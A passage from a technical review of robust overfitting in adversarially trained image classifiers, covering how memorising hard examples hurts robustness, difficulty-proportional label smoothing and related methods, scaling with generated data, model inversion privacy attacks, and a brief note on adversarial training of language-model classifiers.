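$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

The extra term arises because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst alteration from one side of the box to the other, so the gradient is computed at a quite different input. For two nearly identical networks, the first term on the right is close to zero but the second is not. The gradients in PGD training can therefore conflict from one step to the next. TRADES avoids this early on because its accuracy term uses unaltered images, so the network memorises those first and learns to resist the attack later. When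 Dong and colleagues started PGD training on unaltered images and gradually gave more weight to attacked ones, the network learned the random labels too.

PGD training easily fits random labels on the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10, which seems to conflict with this. But in that experiment the other nine tenths had correct labels, which give training a consistent direction until the network is good enough to start memorising. Dong and colleagues likewise found that PGD training still worked when only some of the labels were random. As the random share grew, the gap between training and test accuracy widened, until training failed.

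Explanations based on how steep or complicated a network is do not easily account for the random-label networks. Several standard measures of complexity, including one related to the Lipschitz constant, were sometimes lower for networks that had memorised random labels than for networks trained on true ones. Steeper networks may still be less robust, as Liu and colleagues argue, but these measures do not reliably show how much a network has memorised.

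Wrong labels and one-hot labels are both present from the first epoch, so neither explains why the fall starts when it does. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) address the timing by treating adversarial training as a game between trainer and attacker, as Balcan and colleagues do. While the learning rate is high, the trainer's steps are too coarse to fit fine details, and the two sides are roughly matched. When the rate drops, the trainer can suddenly fit much more, but the attacker is no stronger. The network then memorises non-robust features that the training attack does not suppress but that fail on attacked test images. In support, they report that either restricting the trainer or strengthening the attack reduces robust overfitting.

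This fits the training curves of Lee and colleagues and is compatible with the one-hot account. The labels set a target of high confidence on hard images from the start, but the network can reach it only once the learning rate is lowered. The drop doesn't need to be sudden, though, since Rice and colleagues found that gentler schedules did no better than early stopping.

The balance between trainer and attacker may also account for some overfitting that hard images do not cause. When Xu and colleagues removed every atypical image from CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on typical test images still fell slightly late in training. Liu and colleagues saw no robust overfitting on the 10,000 easiest images of CIFAR-10, so the decline on CIFAR-100 may come from moderately difficult images. The CIFAR-100 images are typical by the standards of ordinary training, and some could still be hard to classify under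 attack.

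## Training methods that limit memorisation

If memorising hard images makes a network less robust, preventing it from fully fitting them should help. Removing the images improved robustness a little, but also discarded whatever the network could have learned from them. Most methods tested since then keep the images and train the network to be less confident about them.

### Softer labels for harder images

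Label smoothing replaces a one-hot label with a less certain one. The true class gets a probability λ below 1, and the other classes share the rest equally. With two classes and the logistic loss, let z be the model's score in favour of the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is

$$\sigma(z)-\lambda, \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-hot label has λ = 1, so the gradient never reaches zero and training keeps raising the score. With λ = 0.9, the gradient is zero at z = 2.2, and training pushes any higher score back down. With λ = 0.5, the gradient is zero at z = 0 and the label carries no information, so the network gains nothing by memorising the image.

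Lee and colleagues first smoothed only part of CIFAR-10, with λ = 0.9. Smoothing the hardest images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing them did, at a smaller cost in standard accuracy, while smoothing the easiest images lowered it. There was no obvious place to draw the line between the two groups, so they proposed difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which smooths every label according to the image's difficulty:

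1. Train as usual until epoch 90, counting how often the network misclassifies each unaltered training image.
2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has difficulty s = 0 and the hardest has s = 1.
3. Give the true class a probability of 1 − (1 − λ)s, where λ is now the value for the hardest image, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

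The count therefore ends before the network starts to memorise hard images.

For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Suppose the error counts run from 0 to 80 and the network has misclassified one cat image 40 times. The image's difficulty is 40/80 = 0.5, so its new label gives "cat" a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and each of the other nine classes 0.25/9, or about 0.028. The hardest image gets 0.5 for its true class, and the easiest keeps its one-hot label. With PGD training, the true class had an average probability of 0.897.

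### DPLS against simpler methods

Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with removing the hardest 10% of images, with smoothing all labels equally, and with multiplying each image's loss by a weight that falls as difficulty rises. These are the results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and robust accuracy measured by Adaptive Auto Attack:

| Method | PGD training, standard | PGD training, robust | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust |
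|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| Lower weights | 86.10% | 53.20% | 84.63% | 54.88% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

Uniform smoothing is the most useful comparison because it softened the labels by nearly the same average amount as DPLS. It left robust accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit of DPLS depends on which images get the softer labels. Across four datasets and both training methods, DPLS raised robust accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 6.8 points, while uniform smoothing lowered it in four.

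The gradient formula suggests why lower weights limited memorisation less than softer labels did. A lower weight makes the gradient smaller but does not change the confidence at which it reaches zero, which is infinite for a one-hot label. The network therefore still memorises the image, only more slowly.

Removing hard images may have helped partly by shifting the network away from difficult classes. That does not explain the gains from DPLS. When used with PGD training, it raised robust accuracy by 1.0 points on the five easier classes and 3.5 points on the five harder ones.

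Lee and colleagues also tried λ = 0.1, which gives all ten classes equal probability in the hardest image's label. The model then gets no label information from that image and very little from others nearly as hard, but robust accuracy was still 53.92% with PGD training and 55.38% with TRADES, the best TRADES result of any λ they tried. The correct labels of the hardest images evidently add little to robustness, as the random-label experiments suggested. They matter for standard accuracy, which fell to 85.20% with PGD training and 84.06% with TRADES.

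The results at small budgets fit the theory less well. At 2/255, DPLS raised robust accuracy under PGD training from 83.04% to 84.51%, although hardly any images are unlearnable at that budget and removing hard images made results worse. Because DPLS rescales difficulty, it always softens some labels, even if every image would be typical under the three-feature model. Softer labels must therefore also help with moderately difficult images, for a reason the three-feature model does not include.

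On SVHN, the measured benefit of DPLS depends heavily on the attack used. Under ordinary PGD, DPLS raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 52.88% to 76.53%, or almost 24 points. Under the stronger attack, it raised accuracy from 35.20% to 42.01%, or about 7 points. Lee and colleagues compare this to gradient masking, where harmful alterations exist but the gradient gives an attack little information for finding them. They had tried to reduce the effect by using soft labels only to update the weights, not to construct the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gains under the two attacks were similar, at 2.0 and 2.2 points.

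### Theorem 9 and the case for proportional smoothing

Lee and colleagues also argue for DPLS theoretically, using the extended three-feature model. Training example i has a robust coordinate with mean α_iηy and a memorisation coordinate with mean γ_iηy, where γ_i is high when α_i is low. According to their Theorem 9, the best smoothing factor λ_i for example i is proportional to α_i.

With two classes, a label with factor λ_i has an average value of (2λ_i − 1)y. Under the simplified loss, and before scaling to length one, the trained weights are

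$$w_0=\sum_i(2\lambda_i-1)(\alpha_i\eta-\varepsilon), \qquad w_{d+1}=\sum_i(2\lambda_i-1)(\gamma_i\eta-\varepsilon)$$

Lee and colleagues want a large robust weight and a small memorisation weight, so they choose each λ_i between 0.5 and 1 to minimise the difference

$$w_{d+1}-w_0=\eta\sum_i(2\lambda_i-1)(\gamma_i-\alpha_i)$$

(Their appendix prints both weights with the opposite sign. This conflicts with their earlier derivation, and minimising the printed expression would smooth the easy examples.)

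The paper does not include the following check. The difference is linear in each λ_i, so the best factor is at an end of the interval, 1 when α_i is greater than γ_i and 0.5 when it is smaller. An example with α = 0.45 and γ = 0.55 therefore gets the same factor, 0.5, as one with α = 0 and γ = 1. A factor of 0.5 removes the example from both sums, so minimising the objective deletes every example beyond a threshold, which is the method DPLS was meant to replace.

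The published proof gets proportional factors by aligning the list of factors with the list of differences between α_i and γ_i. This step would be valid if the factors had a fixed sum of squares, but the problem has no such constraint. The proof also writes γ as a negative multiple of α, which is impossible when both lie between 0 and 1, unless both are zero.

Changing the objective to the ratio of the two weights does not help. As long as both weights are positive, the ratio always moves in one direction as a single factor grows, so the best value is again at an end. Uncertainty about which examples are hard does not help either, because the average of several linear expressions is still linear. A cost for departing from the original label would work. With a cost of c(1 − λ_i)² per example, the best amount of smoothing is

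$$1-\lambda_i=\frac{\eta(\gamma_i-\alpha_i)}{c}$$

for examples with γ_i above α_i, up to a limit of 0.5, and zero for the rest. Smoothing then grows steadily with difficulty. Such a cost is reasonable if correct labels on hard images improve standard accuracy, as the experiments indicate. DPLS may well be a good rule, but the evidence for it is experimental.

### Targets from the network's own predictions

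Dong and colleagues soften the targets without counting errors. They keep a running average p of the network's predictions for each unaltered training image x, and update it every epoch:

$$p \leftarrow 0.9\,p+0.1\,f(x)$$

They then add a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the prediction on the attacked image and this average, which is first rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the average gives the true class a probability of 0.6 when the learning rate drops, and the network's prediction jumps to 0.95. The average rises only to 0.635, so the penalty discourages the network from becoming equally confident on the attacked image. The penalty hardly affects an easy image, whose average for the true class is already close to 1.

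Dong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and PGD training. They compared it with uniform smoothing and with co-teaching, in which two networks filter the training images for each other to avoid noisy labels. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Uniform smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
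| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Averaged predictions | 50.59% | 49.62% |

As in the experiments on DPLS, uniform smoothing helps least, leaving images out helps more, and softening the targets of particular images helps most. Using averaged predictions also beat early stopping, since even the final network was more robust than plain PGD training at its best. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on a WRN-28-10, DPLS reached 53.98% and averaged predictions reached 52.84%.

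According to Liu and colleagues, two other methods that reduce robust overfitting also avoid fitting hard images. Instance-wise adversarial training uses smaller attack budgets for these images. Self-adaptive training replaces their labels with targets based on the network's past predictions, and the network matches these targets much more often than the true labels.

### Confident and uncertain teachers

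In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match a robust teacher's predictions on attacked images. More robust teachers do not reliably produce more robust students. Lee and Chung explain this with their patch model, in which the student can detect the robust feature u but not v, so it cannot classify the unlearnable examples robustly.

Let z be the student's score for the true class and z_T the teacher's. The gradient of the student's loss is σ(z) − σ(z_T), so the teacher's probability σ(z_T) replaces the smoothing factor λ. Lee and Chung compare two teachers that are both robust and confident about the learnable examples. One can use v and is also confident about the unlearnable examples, while the other cannot use v and gives each class a probability of one half on them.

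At the start of training, the student's score is close to zero. On an unlearnable example, the confident teacher then produces a gradient of about −0.5, almost exactly as a one-hot label would, while the uncertain teacher produces a gradient close to zero. By Theorem 4.8, the student learns u in both cases. With the confident teacher, it then memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable example, and its robust test error is at least about one half, as in ordinary adversarial training. With the uncertain teacher, its responses to noise stay as small as they were before training, and its robust test error goes to zero.

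The guarantee for the uncertain teacher has a time limit, but a generous one. Apart from logarithmic factors, it exceeds the time that memorisation takes with the confident teacher by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{mP\,(\sigma_0\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

where m is the number of filters, P the number of patches, and σ₀σ√d the typical response of an untrained filter to a noise patch. With ten filters, ten patches and initial responses of 0.01, the guarantee would last 10,000 times as long as memorisation takes.

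The uncertain teacher's targets are full confidence on examples with a usable robust feature and no confidence on the rest. The correctly calculated minimum of Theorem 9's objective gives the same targets. The theorem shares the main limitation of Lee and Chung's result on ordinary adversarial training, because the training attack can alter only the signal patch.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students with five distillation methods and two teachers. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by its entropy, which can range from 0 to 2.30 with ten classes. The results are averages over the five methods:

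| | Confident teacher (entropy 0.059) | Uncertain teacher (entropy 1.882) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's drop from peak robust accuracy | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |
| Student's AutoAttack accuracy | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's standard accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |

Results differed far more between teachers than between distillation methods. Students of the confident teacher ended up about as robust as the ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained without a teacher, which finished at 41.84%. This similarity is what the theorem implies, though the training settings were not identical.

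The two teachers also differ in size and robustness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. The confident teacher is a WRN-70-16 with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy, and the uncertain one is a smaller WRN-34-20 with 57.71%. Lee and Chung also tested 19 public teachers, and students tended to be more robust when their teacher was more uncertain on the unlearnable images or was itself less robust. But a less robust teacher is probably less confident on many kinds of image, so the correlation cannot show that uncertainty on the unlearnable ones makes students more robust.

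A more controlled test used two teachers from the same ResNet-18 training run, one saved at peak robust accuracy and the other at the end. The earlier teacher reduced robust overfitting in new students, and the later one made it worse. Both had the same architecture and training data, so the larger differences between the public models cannot explain this result. However, the later teacher had not only memorised more but was also less robust on new images, so the test does not fully isolate the cause.

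### Lower weights for some hard images

Xu and colleagues change the weights of images instead of their labels. They argue that an atypical image does harm mainly when it resembles another class, like the plate that looks like an apple. Their method, Benign Adversarial Training, gives each attacked image a poisoning score q, the highest probability the network assigns to any wrong class. If the image has a high memorisation score and the network currently misclassifies it under attack, its loss gets a weight of e^(−aq), where a is 1 or 2. All other images have a weight of 1. With q = 0.8, the weight is 0.45 for a = 1 and 0.20 for a = 2.

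The method adds a second term to the loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of typical images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. Xu and colleagues included this term because removing the atypical images had not completely stopped robust overfitting.

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with a = 1 reached a standard accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 56.9% for PGD training stopped at its most robust point. AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%, and Xu and colleagues accept that the method hardly improves robustness over early stopping. Its advantage is that training can continue to the end. By then, standard accuracy on atypical images had risen from 29.5% to 36.3%, while PGD accuracy on typical images stayed at about 59%. With plain PGD training, PGD accuracy on typical images had fallen to 51% by the time standard accuracy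 peaked. A network can apparently fit many atypical images without losing robustness on typical ones, provided it does not fit certain harmful ones. The method needs a memorisation score for every training image, which would take a lot of computation for a new dataset.

Reducing weights more broadly is riskier. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability that the network assigns to its true class under attack. In a fast version of adversarial training, this raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.48% to 46.15%, while targets based partly on running averages of past predictions raised it to 51.17%. When Lee and colleagues used the weighting in ordinary adversarial training, standard accuracy fell to 25.91% and robust accuracy to 21.93%. The likely cause is that images the network gets wrong receive little weight, so it may never learn them.

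### Higher weights for difficult images

Other methods instead give hard examples more weight. Geometry-aware reweighting gives an image more weight if PGD needs fewer steps to make the network misclassify it. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) gives an image more weight if the network assigns a low probability to its true class. In the three-feature model, multiplying the weight of all hard examples by k has the same effect as multiplying their number by k, so both methods should reduce robust accuracy.

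Xu and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Standard | PGD attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, most robust point | 56.9% | 27.4% | 23.6% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 58.2% | 27.8% | 23.8% |
| MART | 51.8% | 30.4% | 24.4% |

MART's lead over PGD training shrank from 3.0 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack. It also shrank on CIFAR-10, where Lee and colleagues measured a lead of 2.6 points under PGD and 0.4 under Adaptive Auto Attack. TRADES reached 54.08%, compared with 52.19% for MART. On a 50-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, however, MART kept most of its lead under AutoAttack, beating PGD training by 2.2 points with a ResNet-32 and 4.1 with a WRN-28-10.

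Geometry-aware reweighting showed no consistent benefit under AutoAttack, with changes between −0.8 and +1.1 points across these datasets and networks. Liu and colleagues report that later attacks tailored to the method defeated it, which they take as support for their view that fitting hard images does not produce real robustness.

MART gives hard images extra weight, but this may not make the network memorise them. Its standard accuracy on atypical CIFAR-100 images was 25.3%, compared with 29.5% for PGD training, whereas more memorisation should have raised it. The extra weight applies to a term that penalises differences between the network's predictions on the unaltered and attacked versions of an image. Liu and colleagues, who use a similar term, note that a network usually misclassifies both versions of a hard image. Its prediction on the unaltered version is then an easier target than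 the true label. MART can therefore give hard images more weight in this term without forcing the network to be confident about their labels.

The two approaches can also be combined. When Lee and colleagues added DPLS to MART on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 52.19% to 53.18%. Liu and colleagues trained networks on growing sets of CIFAR-10 images, starting with the easiest, and found that the harder images improved robust accuracy as long as training stopped early. Giving hard images more emphasis is compatible with the evidence on memorisation if the network does not have to fit their one-hot labels. Geometry-aware reweighting, however, keeps those labels and gives the most weight to images on which PGD succeeds immediately, including the unlearnable ones.

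## Model size, more data and other domains

Most of these experiments used mid-sized networks trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The most robust networks today are larger and are trained on thousands of times as many images, so hard examples may affect them differently.

### Difficulty depends on the network

Lee and Chung searched for unlearnable CIFAR-10 images with four network designs. They also counted the images that all 60 networks of a design got right, and the last column gives the remainder:

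| Network | Wrong in all 60 | Right in all 60 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

In the three-feature model, a hard example lacks the robust coordinate whichever network trains on it, so the share of hard examples depends only on the dataset. But if the unlearnable images are the hard ones, that share also depends heavily on the network. For at least 7,420 images, some WRN-34-10 can learn the image but no MobileNet-V2 can.

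The mixed column is also a problem for any division of examples into two types. For the largest network it holds 64% of the images, and whether a network gets one of these right depends on the training method or the random seed. A toy model could allow for this by letting the strength of an example's robust feature depend on the network. The hard share would then have to be derived for each network and could no longer be determined from the data alone.

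Lee and Chung conclude that larger networks can represent robust features that smaller ones cannot. This is plausible, but the counts are of training images, which a network can also get right by memorising them. The counts for each training method give some reason for doubt. With PGD training, the number of images that all ten networks got wrong fell from 13,898 for MobileNet-V2 to 2,608 for WRN-34-10. For students of the teacher that was uncertain about unlearnable images, it fell only from 11,926 to 9,682. Training these students did little to reward memorising hard images, but it also did little to reward getting them right.

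Large networks may therefore memorise some of the images that only they can fit. This could explain why removing 10,000 images helped a WRN-28-10, even though only 1,697 are unlearnable for it. A direct test would be to train a large network without the images that only small networks fail to learn, then attack it on those images.

Having fewer unlearnable images does not seem to protect a network from robust overfitting. Under PGD training, Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 ended 5.9 points below its peak robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had a third as many unlearnable images but ended about 5.7 points below its peak. The comparison is rough because the training schedules and attacks differed, but it fits Lee and Chung's theorem, in which a few unlearnable examples are enough to cause the failure.

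### One million generated images

Lee and colleagues also tested whether softer labels for hard images still help when there is far more data. They added one million images from a diffusion model to CIFAR-10 and used robust self-training, a method that lets a trained network label the extra images. They then applied DPLS, which softens labels in proportion to difficulty, to the original images, the generated ones, or both. The first two rows, for TRADES without extra data, give the comparison:

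| Training images | Labels softened | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Original | all | 85.36% | 55.19% |
| Original and generated | none | 84.82% | 57.26% |
| Original and generated | original only | 84.36% | 57.35% |
| Original and generated | generated only | 85.20% | 57.62% |
| Original and generated | all | 84.43% | 57.81% |

The generated images raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points. DPLS then added 0.55 points, half of the 1.11 points it added without them.

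The three-feature model's accuracies depend only on the ratio of typical to hard examples, so it cannot explain the first of these gains unless the generated images are easier than the originals. The linear model of Liu and colleagues explains it better. In the earlier example, training on 100 hard examples instead of 100 easy ones raised the error under attack by 31 points. With 1,000 examples, the same simplified formula gives a difference of 14 points, so hard examples do less damage when there are more of them to average over. In the patch model of Lee and Chung, the time needed to memorise noise grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so more data should postpone memorisation but not prevent it if training continues for long enough.

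Both models fit the smaller benefit of DPLS, but the benefit may simply shrink whenever the starting point is better. Lee and colleagues also combined DPLS with adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its own weights. This method reached 55.54% without extra data, and DPLS again added 0.55 points. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs, so even the difference between 0.55 and 1.11 is uncertain.

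### Current results and scaling

Researchers have since used much larger generated datasets. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with provable robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 300 million generated images. It reached 74% robust accuracy and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Their fitted scaling law levels off at about 90%, and getting close to it would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

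*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains that the plateau arises partly because some attacked images fool people too. The attack has in effect changed the right answer for those images, so some of the difficulty at a budget of 8/255 comes from the data and no network could remove it. The paper also notes that poor generated images limit what scaling can achieve, so their quality matters as well as their number.

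More data also helps provably robust networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that generated images raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points. It also cites Prach and Lampert, who measured a gain of about 5 points for each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set. At that rate, a twentyfold increase in data would add more than 20 points, so the rate evidently does not hold for large generated sets.

The highest robust accuracies on the RobustBench leaderboard appear in a review of its 186 networks by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*:

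| Dataset and budget | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four networks use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's features after training. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

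The CIFAR-10 leader's standard accuracy is 14 points higher than that of the adversarially trained network of Tsipras and colleagues, and 5.9 points lower than that of the best network of any kind with standard training. Much of the 13-point loss that Tsipras and colleagues measured from adversarial training was therefore avoidable with larger networks, better methods and more data. The trade-off theorem still holds for its own model, but that model evidently does not explain most of the loss on CIFAR-10.

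The remaining loss of clean accuracy depends on the comparison. Bunzel could match 41 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 exactly to a standard network of the same design, and their average loss was 7.9 points. The average over ten exact matches on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points. Bunzel also reports a gap of 20.2 points for the leading CIFAR-100 network, but this implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure used for that design on CIFAR-10. The gap would be 5.6 points against the 80.75% listed for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100.

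None of these results show what happens to hard examples at this scale. Lee and Chung's counts only go up to a WRN-34-10 trained on the original 50,000 images. A network trained on another 300 million images may learn robust features in many of the images that now count as unlearnable, or it may have less need to memorise them.

### Memorisation and non-robust features in reconstruction attacks

Lee and colleagues noticed that memorising hard examples resembles learning non-robust features, since both raise standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy. They built this similarity into their model as an assumption. Privacy research offers a way to examine the two separately.

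In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a trained classifier tries to reconstruct what a class's training images looked like. For a face-recognition network, the attacker searches for a picture that the network confidently assigns to a particular person. A separate network then evaluates whether the picture resembles that person. Defences have generally tried to make the classifier retain less information about its training images. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, presented at the ICLR conference, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue that defences should aim for something else.

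They first trained a ResNet-152 on face photographs with shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on the test set, and the attack failed. They used a face-comparison network to measure the distance between the reconstructions and the nearest training photograph of the attacked class. This distance rose from 0.77 with correct labels to 1.25 with shuffled labels.

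They then did the reverse and deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training. The resulting network had a test accuracy of 91.0%. Deleting the pixels gave almost no protection against the attack, which still produced a recognisable face 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network trained on whole photographs and stopped at a similar accuracy.

In a third experiment, Torp and colleagues pushed the network towards using non-robust features. They altered each image until the network classified it as a different, randomly chosen person, and trained the network to give the altered image that person's label. This resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, repeated at every training step alongside ordinary training. The attack's success rate was 84% on the five networks trained without this method and 6.5% on the five trained with it.

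The third result is the most convincing, because the researchers assigned the treatment at random and the effect was very large. They also found that robust accuracy closely predicted the attack's success across 18 networks with and without existing defences. They measured this correlation at perturbation budgets smaller than one brightness level, because all 18 networks had zero robust accuracy at 8/255.

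The shuffled-label result is weaker evidence about memorisation than it appears. Modern inversion attacks are designed to reconstruct the general appearance of a class, and a class with shuffled labels is a random mixture of people with no common appearance. The experiment shows that this kind of attack does not extract memorised photographs, but another kind might. The attacks also use outside image data, which can fill in details of a face that were missing from the classifier's training data, so successful reconstruction after pixels were deleted does not mean that the network stored them.

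Networks that only memorised and networks that relied on non-robust features both resisted reconstruction, so the attack does not distinguish between them and seems to depend on robust features. The networks that only memorised were useless on new photographs, while those that relied on non-robust features were about as accurate as existing defences, or more so. Non-robust features still help a network classify new images that have not been attacked, whereas memorising one image may not help with any others. A fall in robust accuracy could come from either memorisation or non-robust features, so an experiment has to measure memorisation separately, for example by leaving images out of training.

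The same point applies to methods such as DPLS. They may stop a network from memorising hard images without making its training data harder to reconstruct, and if the attack exploits robust features, a more robust network could reveal more of that data. Torp and colleagues suggest this, but their main experiments compare standard networks and privacy defences, not adversarially trained networks. The experiments mainly cover face recognition, and Torp and colleagues leave language models and image generators as an open question.

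### Language models

Recent evidence on adversarially trained language models appears to concern model size, not memorisation, example difficulty or the mix of training data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public results for text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The amount of computation adversarial training needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about four times as much computation. The training recipe also changed with model size, so the exponent does not isolate the effect of size.
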